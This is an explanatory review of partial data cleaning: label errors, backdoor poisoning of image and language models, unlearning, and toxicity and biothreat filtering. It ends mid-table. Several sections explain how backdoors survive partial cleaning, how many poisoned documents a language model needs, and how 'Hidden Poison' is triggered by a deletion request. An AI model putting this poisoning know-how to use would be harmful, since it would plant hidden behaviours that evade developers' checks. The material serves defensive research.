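Guha and colleagues also found a bug in CleanML's software that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. Both teams have since fixed it, but the bug is a reason to be cautious about CleanML's published percentages, especially its comparisons between methods.

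In more recent studies of images, removal mostly helped. *SELECT* (2025) tested models that read text in photographs. Removing the 8.7% of images with suspected label errors raised the accuracy of three models by 0.35 to 1.00 percentage points. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) added wrong labels to two sets of satellite and aerial images, and removing the images detected as mislabelled clearly improved accuracy. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), cleaning and retraining helped most where errors were most common, with gains of 28 to 47 percentage points when 60% of the labels were randomly wrong. Datasets with that many errors probably leave much more room for improvement than the Google Play data.

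That study also shows how hard it can be to tell a difficult image from a mislabelled one. After two training passes through a standard image dataset with no added errors, its method estimated that 9% to 10% of the labels were wrong. After 40 passes, the estimate fell to 1%. But on a version where human annotators had got 41% of the labels wrong, one model's estimate fell from 40% to 19% over the same period. Longer training reduced false alarms but also hid about half of the human errors, presumably because the model had memorised them.

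Tests with artificial errors can make cleaning look easier than it is. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes that every detected error gets its correct label, and notes that in practice relabelling can add new mistakes. Errors that follow a pattern are harder to clean than random ones. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* searches for damaging patterns. When the search could corrupt a quarter of a dataset about employees, AUC fell below 0.45, worse than guessing, with every cleaning method tested.

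### Who gains and who loses

An average can also hide differences between groups of people. Guha and colleagues measured the gaps in recall and precision between men and women, white people and others, and older and younger people. In lending, recall is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves, which matters most to applicants. Precision is the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy, which matters most to the bank.

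Switching suspected wrong labels narrowed the recall gap in 17 of 21 cases and widened it in one, but it widened the precision gap in 10 cases and narrowed it in 7. When the researchers compared groups defined by two attributes, such as Black women and white men, the recall gap narrowed in all 12 cases, while the precision gap widened in 8. Whether cleaning made these models fairer therefore depends on which gap matters more.

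Cleaning outliers had a clearer effect, widening the recall gap between single-attribute groups in 49% of cases and narrowing it in 4%. The detection rule that harmed fairness most flagged a very large number of records, and Guha and colleagues think many of those were false positives.

The label-error detector more often flagged people from the advantaged group. Their records may contain more errors, but Guha and colleagues suspect that the tool detects only the kinds of error common in the majority group and misses those that affect everyone else. They couldn't test this because nobody has verified the labels in these datasets.

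## Poisoned training sets in which only part of the poison is found

Goel and colleagues planted flaws in image datasets to measure the effect of partial cleaning when a developer learns, after training a model, that some of the training data is bad. The developer might learn this from a tip-off or an internal check. One realistic check is to inspect a random sample of the data very thoroughly. If the sample is a tenth of the data and the inspectors make no mistakes, they find about a tenth of the poison.

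Goel and colleagues use the term "corrective unlearning" for the developer's task of removing the effect of all the bad data from a trained model when only some of that data has been identified. Most research on unlearning comes from privacy law, under which people can ask a company to delete their data. The company then knows exactly which records to remove, and retraining from scratch without them fully solves the problem, though it takes a lot of compute. When the list of bad data is incomplete, retraining is only a partial solution because the new model learns from the remaining poison.

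### Deleting most of a backdoor

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has the same number in 100 classes. In each, Goel and colleagues planted their white-patch backdoor in 500 images (1% of the data). They picked some of the 500 at random as the "detected" images, deleted them and trained a model from scratch on the remaining data. They repeated this with detection rates from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten points, and tested whether each model correctly classified unseen photographs with the white patch.

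Retraining brought no improvement until the developer had found about 80% of the poisoned images. A developer who found and deleted 350 of the 500 poisoned images ended up with a model about as vulnerable as the old one. Retraining also did poorly on PCam, a set of images of lymph node tissue, until the developer had found most of the poison.

Partial cleaning was neither better nor worse than no cleaning here. On photographs without the patch, the retrained models were more accurate than the original by an average of 0.75 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.23 on CIFAR-100. This accuracy hardly depended on the detection rate, so a developer who tests only on ordinary photographs can't tell whether the backdoor is gone.

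Goel and colleagues also tested systematic mislabelling by swapping the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and of half the maples and half the oaks in CIFAR-100. In CIFAR-10 they mislabelled 5,000 images, or 10% of the training data, because smaller amounts had no clear effect on how the model classified new images. With swapped labels, retraining without the detected images improved the model steadily as the detection rate rose.

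Counting the labels explains much of the difference. Before cleaning, 2,500 of the 5,000 cats are labelled "dog". If the developer finds and deletes half of those, 1,250 of the remaining 3,750 cats have the wrong label, a third instead of a half. If the developer finds and deletes 80%, 500 of the remaining 3,000 do, or a sixth. Each deletion raises the share of cats that are correctly labelled. In the backdoor case, all 500 patched images have the attacker's label, so after the developer deletes 400 of them, the remaining 100 still all have it.

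By the same logic, repairing the detected images should work better than deleting them. If 400 of the 500 kept their patch but had their true labels restored, the patch would no longer predict the attacker's class. In the five-point regression, deletion preserved the slope and repair reversed it, so neither treatment is safer in general. Goel and colleagues didn't test repair because correct labels are often unavailable.

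They repeated the backdoor experiment with 100 and with 1,000 poisoned images and found similar trends. The experiment with 100 makes the main result less surprising, because 100 poisoned images were enough to create a backdoor, and 100 remain when the developer finds 80% of 500.

### Detection rate and regularity

In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) explain such results by the detection rate and by regularity, which is how far the flawed examples share a pattern.

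To measure regularity, they suggest hiding one flawed example, training a model on some of the others, and checking whether it gives the hidden example its flawed label. The score is the average over many trials with different numbers of flawed examples in the training data. Backdoors score high because a model trained on a few patched images gives the attacker's label to the next one too. Random mislabelling scores low because training on a horse labelled "truck" and a ship labelled "frog" doesn't help the model predict the wrong label on a third image.

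The model can therefore learn a rule from a few remaining patched images that covers every patched image, including those the developer deleted and those the model has never seen. With random mislabelling, the model may memorise the remaining wrong labels, but the damage doesn't spread beyond those examples. Removing 80% of the flaws then removes roughly 80% of the harm, as the proportional picture predicts.

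For a backdoor, a threshold is a better description. Suppose that k poisoned examples are enough to teach the pattern and that the attacker planted n. Cleaning with detection rate α leaves (1 − α)n of them, so the backdoor survives as long as

α ≤ 1 − k/n

The developer has to find more than 80% of the poison when n = 500 and k = 100, and more than 90% when n = 1,000. The true change is probably more gradual, and steps of ten percentage points are too coarse to locate it exactly.

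Schoepf and colleagues tested random mislabelling, swapped classes and a backdoor, each with 1,000 flawed images and at ten detection rates. As the detection rate fell, the results of retraining got worse more abruptly for more regular flaws, as the threshold model would predict.

### How much of the poison a language model's developer must find

The same reasoning applies to language models. Souly and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs, and their experiments also show what partial cleaning would achieve, although they weren't studying data cleaning. They trained models with 500, 250 or 100 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. If an attacker plants 500 documents, the models trained with 250 and 100 are roughly what a developer would get after finding and removing 50% and 80% of them.

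Removing half of the 500 poisoned documents would not have stopped the attack. With 250 documents, the trigger still raised the output's perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable the text is) by more than 200, and an increase of 50 is enough to make text noticeably garbled. Removing 80% would have worked, since the attack failed with 100 documents.

Souly and colleagues suggest why larger models need no more poison than small ones. Larger models train on more clean text, which could dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn something.

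If the number that matters stays fixed, the detection rate a developer needs depends on how many documents the attacker planted:

| Documents planted | Detection rate that leaves 250 | Detection rate that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 1,250 | 80% | 92% |
| 2,500 | 90% | 96% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% |

A detector that finds 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents leaves 250, which is enough for a working backdoor. Removing the detected documents cuts the poison's share of the data by about 90% but makes the developer no safer from this attack. Each time the attacker doubles the number of poisoned documents, the detector has to halve the share it misses to leave the same number behind. The developer doesn't know how many there were, so they can't tell from the number they found whether they have found enough.

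The figure of 250 comes from tests of a simple behaviour, printing gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues found that success also depended on the number of poisoned examples when they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, when the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They don't know whether more complicated behaviours need more poisoned documents.

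Two of their results are more encouraging for developers. When many poisoned examples fell into the same training batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their paper leaves open whether a backdoor from pretraining survives all the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

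### Deletions that activate the poison

In Goel and colleagues' experiments, deleting part of the poison was at worst useless. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which partial deletion does harm. The attacker plants two groups of images. The first would make the model misclassify one chosen picture, and the second cancels that effect, so a model trained on both behaves normally. If somebody deletes only the second group and retrains, the new model misclassifies that picture.

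For that picture, partial cleaning is worse than none. The model is right before any deletion, wrong after the partial deletion, and would be right again if the developer deleted both groups. Correcting only the mislabelled positives in a two-class problem did damage in the same way, by removing errors that had been offsetting others, but here an attacker arranged the balance on purpose.

The attacker also chooses when to set off the attack, by requesting the deletion under a privacy law such as the European Union's GDPR. The attack works even if the company honours the request in the most thorough way, by retraining from scratch. Di and colleagues give the example of a social media platform whose filter suddenly lets through a damaging picture of a politician just before an election.

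The tests of the attack used CIFAR-10 and six types of neural network. In the trials where the first group worked on its own, the second group hid the first group's effect at least 70% of the time for four of the network types and about 30% of the time for the other two. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 81% and 87%, depending on the network type, and hardly changed at any stage, so routine testing wouldn't reveal the attack.

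The attack was less convincing on two sets of larger photographs. The first group worked in only 25% to 50% of trials, the planted images made up about 13% of the training data, and accuracy on ordinary images varied by up to 7 percentage points. All the experiments were small, with three to ten trials per setting. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) extends the idea to backdoors that stay inactive until a deletion request.

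A detector could cause the same damage by accident if it found the cancelling images and missed the others. It would have to miss one group more often than the other, because a detector that missed images at random would remove both groups equally. Di and colleagues report that their attack still worked after random deletions from both groups. They also found that the two groups look similar in the model's internal features, so a detector using those features is less likely to separate them. The attacker chose the deletions in their experiments, so the results show that a partial deletion can activate poison, but not how often ordinary cleaning would do so.

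### Removing the whole effect with a partial list

A developer with a partial list could try to use the detected images to find the rest. Goel and colleagues expect this to work when the flaws are easy to recognise and the list is long. Results from learning theory suggest that it may be impossible when the list is short and the flaws are well hidden. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and in the main experiment the developer had at most 500 poisoned examples to learn from.

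The alternative is to change the trained model directly. Like retraining, most of the methods that Goel and colleagues tried failed on the backdoor because they continue to train on data that contains the undetected poison. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the developer had identified all the poisoned data, and still found that the results of such methods varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings.

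Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, did much better because it involves no further training. For each parameter θᵢ it estimates two quantities: Fᵢ, the parameter's importance for the detected poison, and Aᵢ, its importance for the training data as a whole. Importance here means how strongly the loss reacts to the parameter. Where Fᵢ is more than τ times Aᵢ, with τ a threshold chosen by the developer, SSD shrinks the parameter:

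θᵢ → βθᵢ, with β = min(λAᵢ/Fᵢ, 1)

The constant λ sets the strength of the shrinking. The data used to calculate Aᵢ includes the undetected poison, but the poison is such a small share that it barely affects the average.

Given only 10% of the poisoned images, SSD restored the model's accuracy on patched photographs. It took under two minutes, compared with 50 for retraining. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100. On the swapped labels, SSD brought no improvement and still lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 5.4 points, respectively.

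Goel and colleagues looked at the importance ratios to find out why. A few parameters were up to 800 times as important for the backdoor poison as for the rest of the data, while no ratio reached 200 for the swapped labels. The confusion between cats and dogs seems to be spread over many parameters that the model also needs for other things, so shrinking a few of them doesn't remove it.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) improved on SSD in *Potion*. They estimated importance with a method that produces fewer extreme values, so the model loses fewer useful parameters by mistake. They also kept changing more parameters until the number of detected images given the attacker's label fell to a fifth of what it was. They didn't aim for zero because some poisoned images really belong to the attacker's class, and the model would have to get worse to misclassify those.

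The researchers tested Potion with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned images in both CIFAR datasets. The second and third columns below show averages over detection rates from 10% to 100%, and the last column shows results when the developer has found only one poisoned image. "Healed" is measured relative to a model retrained without any poison.

| Method | Poison healed | Change in ordinary accuracy, percentage points | Poison healed with one image found |
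|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% |
| Retraining without the detected images | 40.7% | +0.04 | 19.5% |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.68 | 18.2% |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.41 | 68.0% |

Potion took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, while retraining took 141 seconds. A single run of SSD took 4 seconds, but Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each result.

These figures are for backdoors only. When Schoepf and colleagues averaged results over random mislabelling, swapped classes and a backdoor, Potion cut accuracy on clean test images from 90% to 53%. It raised the share of flawed images that the model classified correctly from 35% to 49%, but retraining raised it to 54% and kept clean accuracy at 90%. A developer who doesn't know what kind of flaw they have would therefore do better to retrain than to use Potion. Schoepf and colleagues' own method, REM, steers the flaws into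 extra neurons and removes those neurons. With REM, the model classified 81% of flawed images correctly and lost no accuracy on clean ones.

Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, do without the original training data altogether. Their developer knows what the flaw looks like and makes a small set of new examples with the same flaw. Training the model briefly on these makes the flaw worse and moves the parameters from θ to θ_worse. The method then moves them the opposite way:

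θ_new = θ − a × (θ_worse − θ)

For a backdoor, the developer chooses the smallest step size a at which the model gives the attacker's label to at most 1% of the new patched examples. This approach, called task arithmetic, works only if the parameter changes that produce the flaw are largely separate from those that produce the model's useful abilities.

In a large pretrained image model, the separation seems good enough. Mozafari and colleagues poisoned between 2% and 20% of the data and scored each method by multiplying its accuracy on ordinary images by the share of patched images on which the attack failed. Their method scored 90.3% on average, close to the 94.5% of a model trained without poison. Potion scored 54.5% and collapsed at high poison rates. Like their method, it had to work from new examples, though it was designed to use the poisoned training images. Fine-tuning on correctly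 labelled images without the patch left the backdoor fully working.

For label errors, fine-tuning on correctly labelled data can work better than task arithmetic. On Clothing1M, a dataset of clothing photographs with real label errors, task arithmetic raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%, while fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images raised it to 71.6%. In networks without pretraining, task arithmetic recovered on average only about a third of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

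Leftover poison doesn't always bring a backdoor back. The method in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes one training step away from the detected data, resets the parameters most closely tied to it, and then fine-tunes on everything else. On CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images, it restored high accuracy on the poisoned images when the developer had found only ten, even though the other 90 were still in the fine-tuning data. But on CIFAR-100, a slower method called BadT, which pushes the model's answers on the detected images towards random ones, removed the poison more successfully, although it had done badly in Goel and colleagues' tests on the same dataset.

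## Filtering toxic and unsafe text before pretraining

A developer who could find every poisoned example would delete them all, because a backdoor has no legitimate use, but some toxic text may be useful for training. A model that has read few insults may write fewer of them, but it may also be worse at recognising them and harder to train out of using the ones it knows. So when filtering makes a model worse, the filter may have missed toxic documents, removed harmless ones by mistake, or removed toxic ones that would have taught the model something useful. A better detector would help with the first two problems but not the third.

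Developers still filter unsafe text before pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes removing sexual content and personal data before pretraining, then training a separate version of the model on safety data and merging its behaviour into the final model. Some filters are simple word lists. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four filters, including a list of sexual words that was also used to clean C4, a large collection of web text common in research.

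### Less toxicity, but also less coverage

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) varied the strength of a toxicity filter. They scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments, which estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is toxic. "Toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. For each of three thresholds, they removed the documents that scored above it, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest, and had the model continue the same prompts 25 times each. The last two columns show how often Perspective API rated at least one of the 25 continuations as toxic.

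| Documents removed | Documents kept | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Each stronger filter reduced toxicity by this measure. Only about 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so even the mildest filter removed every document that the classifier scored as more likely toxic than not. Toxicity kept falling as the researchers removed documents with lower scores, perhaps because the classifier had scored some of them too low. Partial cleaning was better than none, even if the filters missed some toxic text.

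Human raters also found less toxicity after filtering, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the continuations with high automatic toxicity scores to be non-toxic. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might mostly remove mentions of gay people, and the improved score would then overstate the reduction in toxicity.

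Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents, as intended, but also by 7% on the least toxic. The loss rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, and more on text about female actors than on text about male actors, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about both equally well. These gaps probably come from false positives, since toxicity classifiers are more likely to flag harmless text when it is by or about minorities.

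Losing text to filtering may matter more as computing budgets grow. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) tested quality filters rather than toxicity filters and concluded that, with enough compute, "the best data filter is no data filter". Its models even benefited from training on documents whose words were in random order.

The strictest toxicity filter also made the model's internal representations slightly less useful for detecting toxicity. A classifier that Welbl and colleagues built on those representations had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.73 instead of 0.78. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) describes the same tradeoff, in which a developer may have to choose between a model that produces less toxic text and one that identifies it better. Later fine-tuning reduced, but didn't eliminate, the effects of such choices.

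### Adding toxic text to make a model less toxic

If toxic text helps a model recognise toxicity, it might also help developers suppress toxicity later. Li and colleagues, who argue that bad data can produce good models, tested this with Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. They trained two models on each of several mixtures, in which posts from 4chan, an online forum known for offensive content, made up 0% to 25% of the text in steps of five percentage points. Every mixture contained the same clean text, about 20 billion tokens from C4, so a loss of clean text couldn't explain any difference between the models.

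Their explanation concerns how a model represents concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

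where each v is a direction of length 1. If Eᵢ is close to 0, a developer can suppress concept i without affecting the others. If it is close to 1, suppressing it also changes some other concept. In a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added more examples of it, its entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8.

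Including 25% 4chan text in the training data changed Olmo-1B's representations only slightly. Simple classifiers that detect toxicity from the activations became about one percentage point more accurate on average. But a few parts of the model became noticeably better at separating toxic text from other text, and those are the parts a developer would use to control the model.

The researchers then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 selected components away from toxicity as the model generates text. Another was DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, again scored by Perspective API, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about demographic groups. The last two columns show the loss on ordinary web text.

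| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

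The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained on clean data when neither was treated further, but less toxic after every treatment in the table. With steering, the benefit peaked at 10% toxic text and shrank at higher proportions, though the steered models were still less toxic than the clean one.

Steering reduces the 4chan model's language ability more than the clean model's, so comparing them at equal steering strengths slightly favors the 4chan model. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model give nearly the same loss, 2.85 and 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). With weak steering, which barely reduces either model's language ability, the 4chan model's advantage is more consistent.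 The smallest toxicity scores are the least certain, given what Welbl and colleagues found about Perspective API after strong detoxification.

An attack that searches for text strings that make a model misbehave gave weaker evidence. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful prompts against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could be due to chance.

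These models also suggest that if a developer started with 20% 4chan text, removed about half of it and then applied DPO, toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts would fall from 16.0 to 13.0. Removing all of it would instead raise toxicity to 29.7. The harm here comes entirely from losing useful bad examples, so a detector that misses half of them does better than a perfect one.

These experiments don't show that ordinary filters leave in the right amount of toxic text. In them, 4chan supplied 10% of the text, whereas less than 1% of documents in C4 are likely to be toxic. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment, and the proportion that worked for a small model trained on 20 billion tokens may not work for a large model.

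### Rewriting unsafe text instead of deleting it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, compared deleting unsafe text with keeping it in other forms. They scored web documents for safety from 0 (safe) to 5 with two detectors, a language model and a smaller classifier, and used the higher score for each document to miss as little unsafe text as possible. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data.

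All the models went through the same safety training, and afterwards almost none of them complied with harmful requests. Differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which can weaken the effects of safety training even though the problems are unrelated to safety. The model pretrained on raw data then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model pretrained only on documents with a score of 0 complied with 43.8%.

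The researchers next added other material to the safe documents. They had a language model rewrite text with scores of 1 to 3 to explain the sensitive content and give it context. For instance, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. With this text included, compliance fell to 33.6%. Adding dialogues based on the documents with scores of 4 and 5, in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, lowered it to 25.1%, and adding educational texts about why such requests are harmful lowered it to 20.0%.

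Documents that the detectors missed probably don't explain the rise from 38.8% to 43.8%, because the raw data contained them too, along with all the detected ones. Missed documents could have done more harm after filtering only if the deleted text had been counteracting them. Maini and colleagues think the filtered model did worse because it had never seen unsafe patterns and so hadn't learned how to respond to them.

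The comparison doesn't fully establish this, because the detectors also flagged many harmless documents, and some of those may have taught the model how to discuss sensitive subjects. A general loss of ability seems less likely, because the average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw data and 42.7% with only the safe documents. Training another model after deleting an equal amount of text at random would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

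Another alternative to deleting unsafe text is to mark it. The researchers inserted a special marker at random points in unsafe passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations that are likely to lead to the marker. Together with the other measures, this reduced compliance to about 8%. Introducing the marker only in the later instruction training left compliance at about 30%. The marker serves the same purpose as the extra input for unrepaired records in the five-point regression.

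The timing of such measures also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) introduced safety data at different stages and again tested the models after fine-tuning on mathematics. With ordinary text generation, adding the data from the beginning of pretraining or from a fifth of the way through worked best.

### Filtering dangerous knowledge

Filtering worked much better when the target was scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to make open-weight models safer. Anyone can download such a model and train it further, so its developer can't rely on safety training staying in place. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and removed documents related to biological threats. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions that serves as a relatively harmless stand-in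 for weapons knowledge.

The filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. If a document contained at least two of them, the filter either deleted it or passed it to a classifier for a second check. On a labelled test set, the word list found about 98% of the relevant documents, but when the test set included ordinary web pages, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

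O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, filtering with the word list lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 35.4%. In a harder version, where the model doesn't see the options together, accuracy fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the same as guessing. General ability hardly changed.

The filtered models also remained substantially resistant to relearning the removed material when the researchers trained them on 305 million tokens of similar text over 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers apply after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of these safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' ignorance.

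Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with giving the model such passages.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) is less encouraging about durability, finding that fine-tuning could reverse the effects of filtering at relatively low cost in models trained on protein sequences. One possible reason is that the missing data are easy to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training material than paying for computing, but all the sequences in the protein study came from public sources.

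### Why facts and dispositions may behave differently

O'Brien and colleagues suggest an explanation for why filtering worked for biology but not for toxicity. Knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model trained without those documents has little from which to reconstruct the facts. A disposition, such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, requires no precise information. A model trained without abusive posts still learns the words and grammar needed to write one.

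Regularity probably matters here too, just as it explained why a few patched images could preserve a backdoor. Abusive posts share a style that a model can pick up from a few examples. But a model trained on a missed biology paper learns mainly the facts in that paper, so removing 98% of such papers should remove most of the knowledge. The exception is a fact that many documents repeat, because the model may learn it from a single missed copy.

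The two goals also require different things of the finished model. To avoid being toxic or to refuse a harmful request, the model has to recognise what it should avoid, and bad examples can help with that. It doesn't need to recognise anything to avoid stating a fact it doesn't know.

To test their explanation, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on raw data and one on filtered data. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This supports the distinction between knowledge and dispositions. However, these models were also much smaller than the biology models, and the researchers warn against assuming that large models behave the same way.

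*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data. The researchers removed medical text from pretraining, then trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. When they removed individual medical tokens, the model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of non-medical questions. But when they removed whole documents, the model refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones.

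The researchers think the first model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This wouldn't work for toxicity, because toxic sentences consist largely of words that also appear in harmless ones. It also didn't allow fine distinctions within medicine, where the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling text about neurology from text about infectious diseases.

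### When the filter misses more

The medical experiments also provide the most direct test of detection errors in pretraining. The researchers took their best classifier, which agreed with the reference labels on a share a = 0.89 of tokens, and flipped its decisions at random with probability r. A decision is then wrong if the classifier was right and the researchers flipped it, or if it was wrong and they left it alone:

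error rate = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Flipping 10% of the decisions raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. When the error rate was low, a small increase made filtering much less effective, and further errors did less damage. Flipping a correct decision produces a missed medical token or a false positive, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the detection rate. Still, it suggests that the last few missed examples matter a lot to a developer who wants a model to know almost nothing about a subject.

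O'Brien and colleagues found that changing their filter mattered much less. With the word list alone, average accuracy on the two versions of the biology test was 29.9%. When they used the classifier to put some of the flagged documents back, accuracy rose only to 30.5%, compared with 39.7% without filtering, and average general ability rose from 55.5% to 57.4%. However, both filters were strict, so these results provide little evidence about a filter that misses a large share of the dangerous documents.

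A filter that judges whole documents also tends to miss short passages in documents about something else. The language model GPT-2, for example, learned some French from English web pages that quoted French sentences. Missed passages may be one reason why removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole documents in the medical experiments. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30.

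Filtering became more effective as the models grew, up to the largest size tested. The researchers caution that this trend might reverse, because a much more capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

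## Filtering and relabelling human preference pairs

A toxic document influences a model directly, because the model learns to predict its words, whereas a wrong preference label first changes the scores that a reward model gives. The policy then learns to write whatever scores well, and this second step can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong bias in the policy's outputs.

### From labels to rewards

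Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability p that one response is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. The difference equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

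Now suppose that each label flips at random with probability e. As in the two-class problem with equal flip rates, the probability that a label favours A becomes

(1 − 2e)p + e

With e = 0.2, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74, 0.6 becomes 0.56, and 0.5 stays the same. The probabilities move towards 0.5 but keep their order as long as e is below 0.5. The better answer still gets the higher reward, but by a smaller margin, which falls from 2.2 to about 1.05 at p = 0.9.

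*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) measured this shrinkage by randomly swapping labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the preferred answers' average lead in a reward model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 33% halved it in one with 2 billion. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scores the preferred answer higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were swapped, so a developer who checks only accuracy would probably miss the problem.

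A policy can learn from preference labels that contain many random errors. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a model with 770 million parameters on labels with known error rates and measured its win rate, which is how often its answers beat those of the starting model. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, ten more points of error lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. But training improved the model even with 45% of the labels wrong.

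Someone who knows e can also undo the shrinkage. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) counts each pair twice, once as labelled with weight (1 − e)/(1 − 2e) and once reversed with weight −e/(1 − 2e). On average, this gives the loss that correct labels would have given. The correction reduces precision, since the paper's bound on the policy's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), which is 1.7 at 20% errors and 5 at 40%.

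### Removing the errors that favour short answers

All of this assumes that errors are equally likely in every pair, and partial cleaning can break that assumption. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, each with a long and a short answer. The longer answer is truly better in 500 of them, and annotators choose the wrong answer in 20% of each half. That makes 100 errors in favour of short answers and 100 in favour of long ones. Annotators therefore choose the longer answer in 400 + 100 = 500 pairs, so length has no net effect.

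A detector now finds all 100 errors that favoured the short answer and none of the others.

| Treatment | Pairs | Wrong labels | Longer answer preferred | Log-odds in favour of length |
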